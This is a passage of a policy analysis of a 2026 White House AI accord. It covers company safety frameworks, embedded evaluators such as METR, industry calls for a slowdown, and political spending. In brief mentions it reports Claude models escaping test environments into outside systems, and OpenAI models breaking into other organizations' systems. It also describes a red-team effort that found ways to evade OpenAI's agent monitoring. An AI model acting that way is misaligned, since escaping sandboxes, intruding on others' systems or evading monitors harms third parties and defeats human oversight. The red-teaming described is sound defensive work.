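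| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 | Internal safety councils | Outside testers of its Gemini models | Parent company's general committees |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | No separate team widely known | Apollo Research, for a 2026 model | General audit and risk committee |
| Nvidia | Published risk assessment for its models | No separate team widely known | No regular evaluator widely known | General committees |
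| SpaceX (xAI) | Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Staff responsible for particular risks | Government testers, under the May agreement | No AI safety committee widely known |

The first layer was largely in place, and for most signatories it repeated part of an existing duty under California's SB 53. However, a published framework does not guarantee good controls. Before the accord, Anthropic had disclosed four cases, by Mascellino's count, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorized access to outside systems.

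OpenAI made the clearest reported improvement to its internal controls after signing. Two researchers, one from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks trying to evade the system that monitors its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways to evade it. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company has since extended monitoring to every such run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

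This was a real safety gain, but the testers influenced it much more directly than the White House did. METR examined the system as it stood on 21 July, ten weeks before the accord.

The accord's second layer calls for the most change at Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The other three companies already had staff who reviewed safety decisions, although such staff do not always work independently of the people they check. By 5 December, none of the six had announced creating a team because of the accord, so the 31 December deadline will be the first useful test.

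The fourth layer requires little change at OpenAI, whose safety committee became independent of management in 2024. The other companies would probably have to create a committee or give an existing one new duties. The FTC set a precedent for making this layer binding when it required Facebook, as part of a 2019 privacy settlement, to create an independent privacy committee of directors. Meta cannot drop that committee without violating the order.

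A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, had already proposed a stricter version of the third layer. According to EY, the bill would make outside audits compulsory, but EY thought in June that Congress was unlikely to pass sweeping AI legislation that year. If the companies signed the accord partly to head off such a law, they were responding to Congress more than to the White House.

### Evaluators inside the companies

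On 15 October, sixteen days after the signing, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

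| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | METR can publish without Anthropic's approval | Each group publishes independently |
| What the company may remove | Narrow redactions that it can require | Confidential information |
| Delay | No veto over publication | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

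Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish, so METR's terms don't represent all of its outside testing. For OpenAI, much depends on what it considers confidential. A company could reasonably redact a method for stealing its model, but a rule that allows this might also let it hide how often a safeguard failed. Publishing the number and general subject of any redactions would make this easier to judge.

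A delay can also make a finding less useful. If an assessor discovers a flaw a week before a release, readers gain much more from learning about it before the release than two months later. OpenAI's term lets it request a delay but not impose one, though an assessor that wants its access renewed may be reluctant to refuse.

The comparison with bank examiners also has limits. Federal examiners answer to the government, and a bank cannot end an examination because it dislikes the results. METR is a nonprofit that depends on the developer for access. But six people with broad access can learn things that an outside auditor reading selected documents would miss. METR also works inside both companies, which gives it an unusual chance to compare their safeguards.

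These arrangements go beyond the accord, which does not require auditors to work inside a company or publish anything. But the accord probably did not cause them, because negotiating this kind of access usually takes longer than sixteen days and both companies had worked with METR for years. The other four companies signed the same document but had not announced similar arrangements by early December.

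OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by naming a group that already works with them. That would be weak evidence that the deadline made them hire one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the task force's deadline is enough to make a particular company hire an auditor. If the company had a 95 percent chance of hiring one anyway, learning that it did so raises that estimate only to 21 percent. If the company had a 20 percent chance of hiring one anyway, the estimate rises to 56 percent.

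Nvidia and perhaps SpaceX are closer to the second case, so giving an auditor real access at either would be much stronger evidence of Clayton's influence than doing so at Anthropic. The audit contract would also matter, because an auditor hired only to check whether SpaceX had written a safety framework would satisfy the deadline without learning whether xAI followed it.

### When companies ask to slow down

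In July and September 2026, people in the industry called for restraint, a reversal of the usual positions. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Four months earlier, Musk was among those who spoke to Trump before Trump withdrew an order for a voluntary review.

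The White House declined. Clayton, who was not yet AI czar, rejected calls for a pause that month, and Trump promised on the day of the accord not to limit AI development. A president can back international research without a new statute, so at least the employees' request failed because of the administration's priorities, not its lack of legal power.

A coordinator can steer companies toward something they already want, because a developer can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. If Clayton got the leading developers to wait together, and checked that they did, that would be steering even if no company objected, because each would be taking a step it would not have taken by itself. A coordinator's influence should therefore be measured against what each company would do alone, whatever its chief executive says in public.

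The companies' requests might also be weak evidence that they want a slowdown, because an executive who expects the White House to refuse can ask for one without giving up any revenue. On 29 September, OpenAI unveiled many products at its developer conference. Basu reports that the company also planned to raise at least $30 billion privately, while Altman said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Delaying a listing is a smaller sacrifice for a company that can raise so much money elsewhere.

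During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company. Months after those warnings, its models started breaking into other organizations' systems. If that account is right, OpenAI could have been more cautious regardless of what its rivals did. But its halt to a model rollout the day before the speech, presumably at some cost, is evidence that it was willing to be cautious.

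A slowdown could also preserve the lead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta would have less opportunity to catch up and Nvidia might sell fewer chips. Neither Meta's Mark Zuckerberg nor Nvidia's Jensen Huang was among the reported backers of Amodei's call. These differing interests explain why agreement among all six would be harder to get than agreement among the laboratories already in front.

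Several developers have asked for rules that would bind their competitors too. On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal framework. Altman met congressional leaders that week, according to Khan. OpenAI was also pursuing state regulation. Semafor's sources said the White House had approved of that strategy, even though Trump had ordered a campaign against burdensome state laws.

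Officials considered Hassabis's preferred solution, a regulator run by the industry. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order for a self-regulatory organization covering the makers of the most advanced models. Like the order Trump refused to sign in May, the draft didn't have enough support inside the administration to go ahead when expected. A coordinator with the president's backing could break such a deadlock even without any power over the companies.

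Amodei has since asked Congress for binding limits, including government power to block dangerous training. A company that favors such a law may see Clayton's voluntary deadlines mainly as preparation for it. The company can meet them easily and still think the government has done too little.

### Money for candidates

Developers and their investors can also try to change who writes the rules. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that supports light federal regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

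Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own committees, mainly on state races. Innovation Council Action, which supports Trump's AI agenda and is led by his former aide Taylor Budowich, announced plans to spend at least $100 million on the midterms. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

These figures mix money already raised with planned spending, so adding them would give a false total. But even Anthropic's contribution, the smallest of the four, was twice the yearly budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing center.

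The model of voluntary agreements helps explain why such spending can pay off. A $20 million contribution that lowers the chance of a law by one percentage point is worthwhile for a company that expects the law to cost it more than $2 billion. The spending also reduces the commitments the company would accept in a voluntary accord, since it has less to fear from refusing. Election spending may therefore weaken a coordinator's influence even if every company keeps its promises.

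Anthropic paid to make regulation more likely. A law would impose costs on the company, but it could also restrain its rivals, reduce the risk of a disaster or reassure its customers. It could also keep out smaller competitors, which is the explanation Sacks favors.

| Company | The order canceled in May | The September call to slow down | Political money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported it, according to Semafor | Altman backed it | Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's main super PAC in 2025 |
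| Anthropic | Welcomed the June version | Amodei made it | $20 million to Public First Action |
| Google | Welcomed the June version | Hassabis backed it | $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration |
| Meta | Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before he canceled | No reported support from Zuckerberg | $65 million planned, mainly for state races |
| Nvidia | No reported part | No reported support from Huang | $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration |
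| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk spoke to Trump before he canceled | Musk backed it | Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections |

Brockman's and Musk's contributions were personal, and both men had interests beyond AI. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was helping to fund opponents of strict state regulation while the company was supporting some state rules. A coordinator who assumes that a company and its leaders share one position can misjudge what the leaders will support.

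The money did not prevent a political setback for the industry. Democrats won sweeping victories on 3 November, and three days later the White House cancelled a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). The headline described the results as "anti-AI", although voters were choosing candidates on many other issues. Both men's companies nevertheless sent representatives to the task force's meeting on 3 December and accepted its dates. By then, the president still opposed strict rules, but Congress would soon be more likely to write them.
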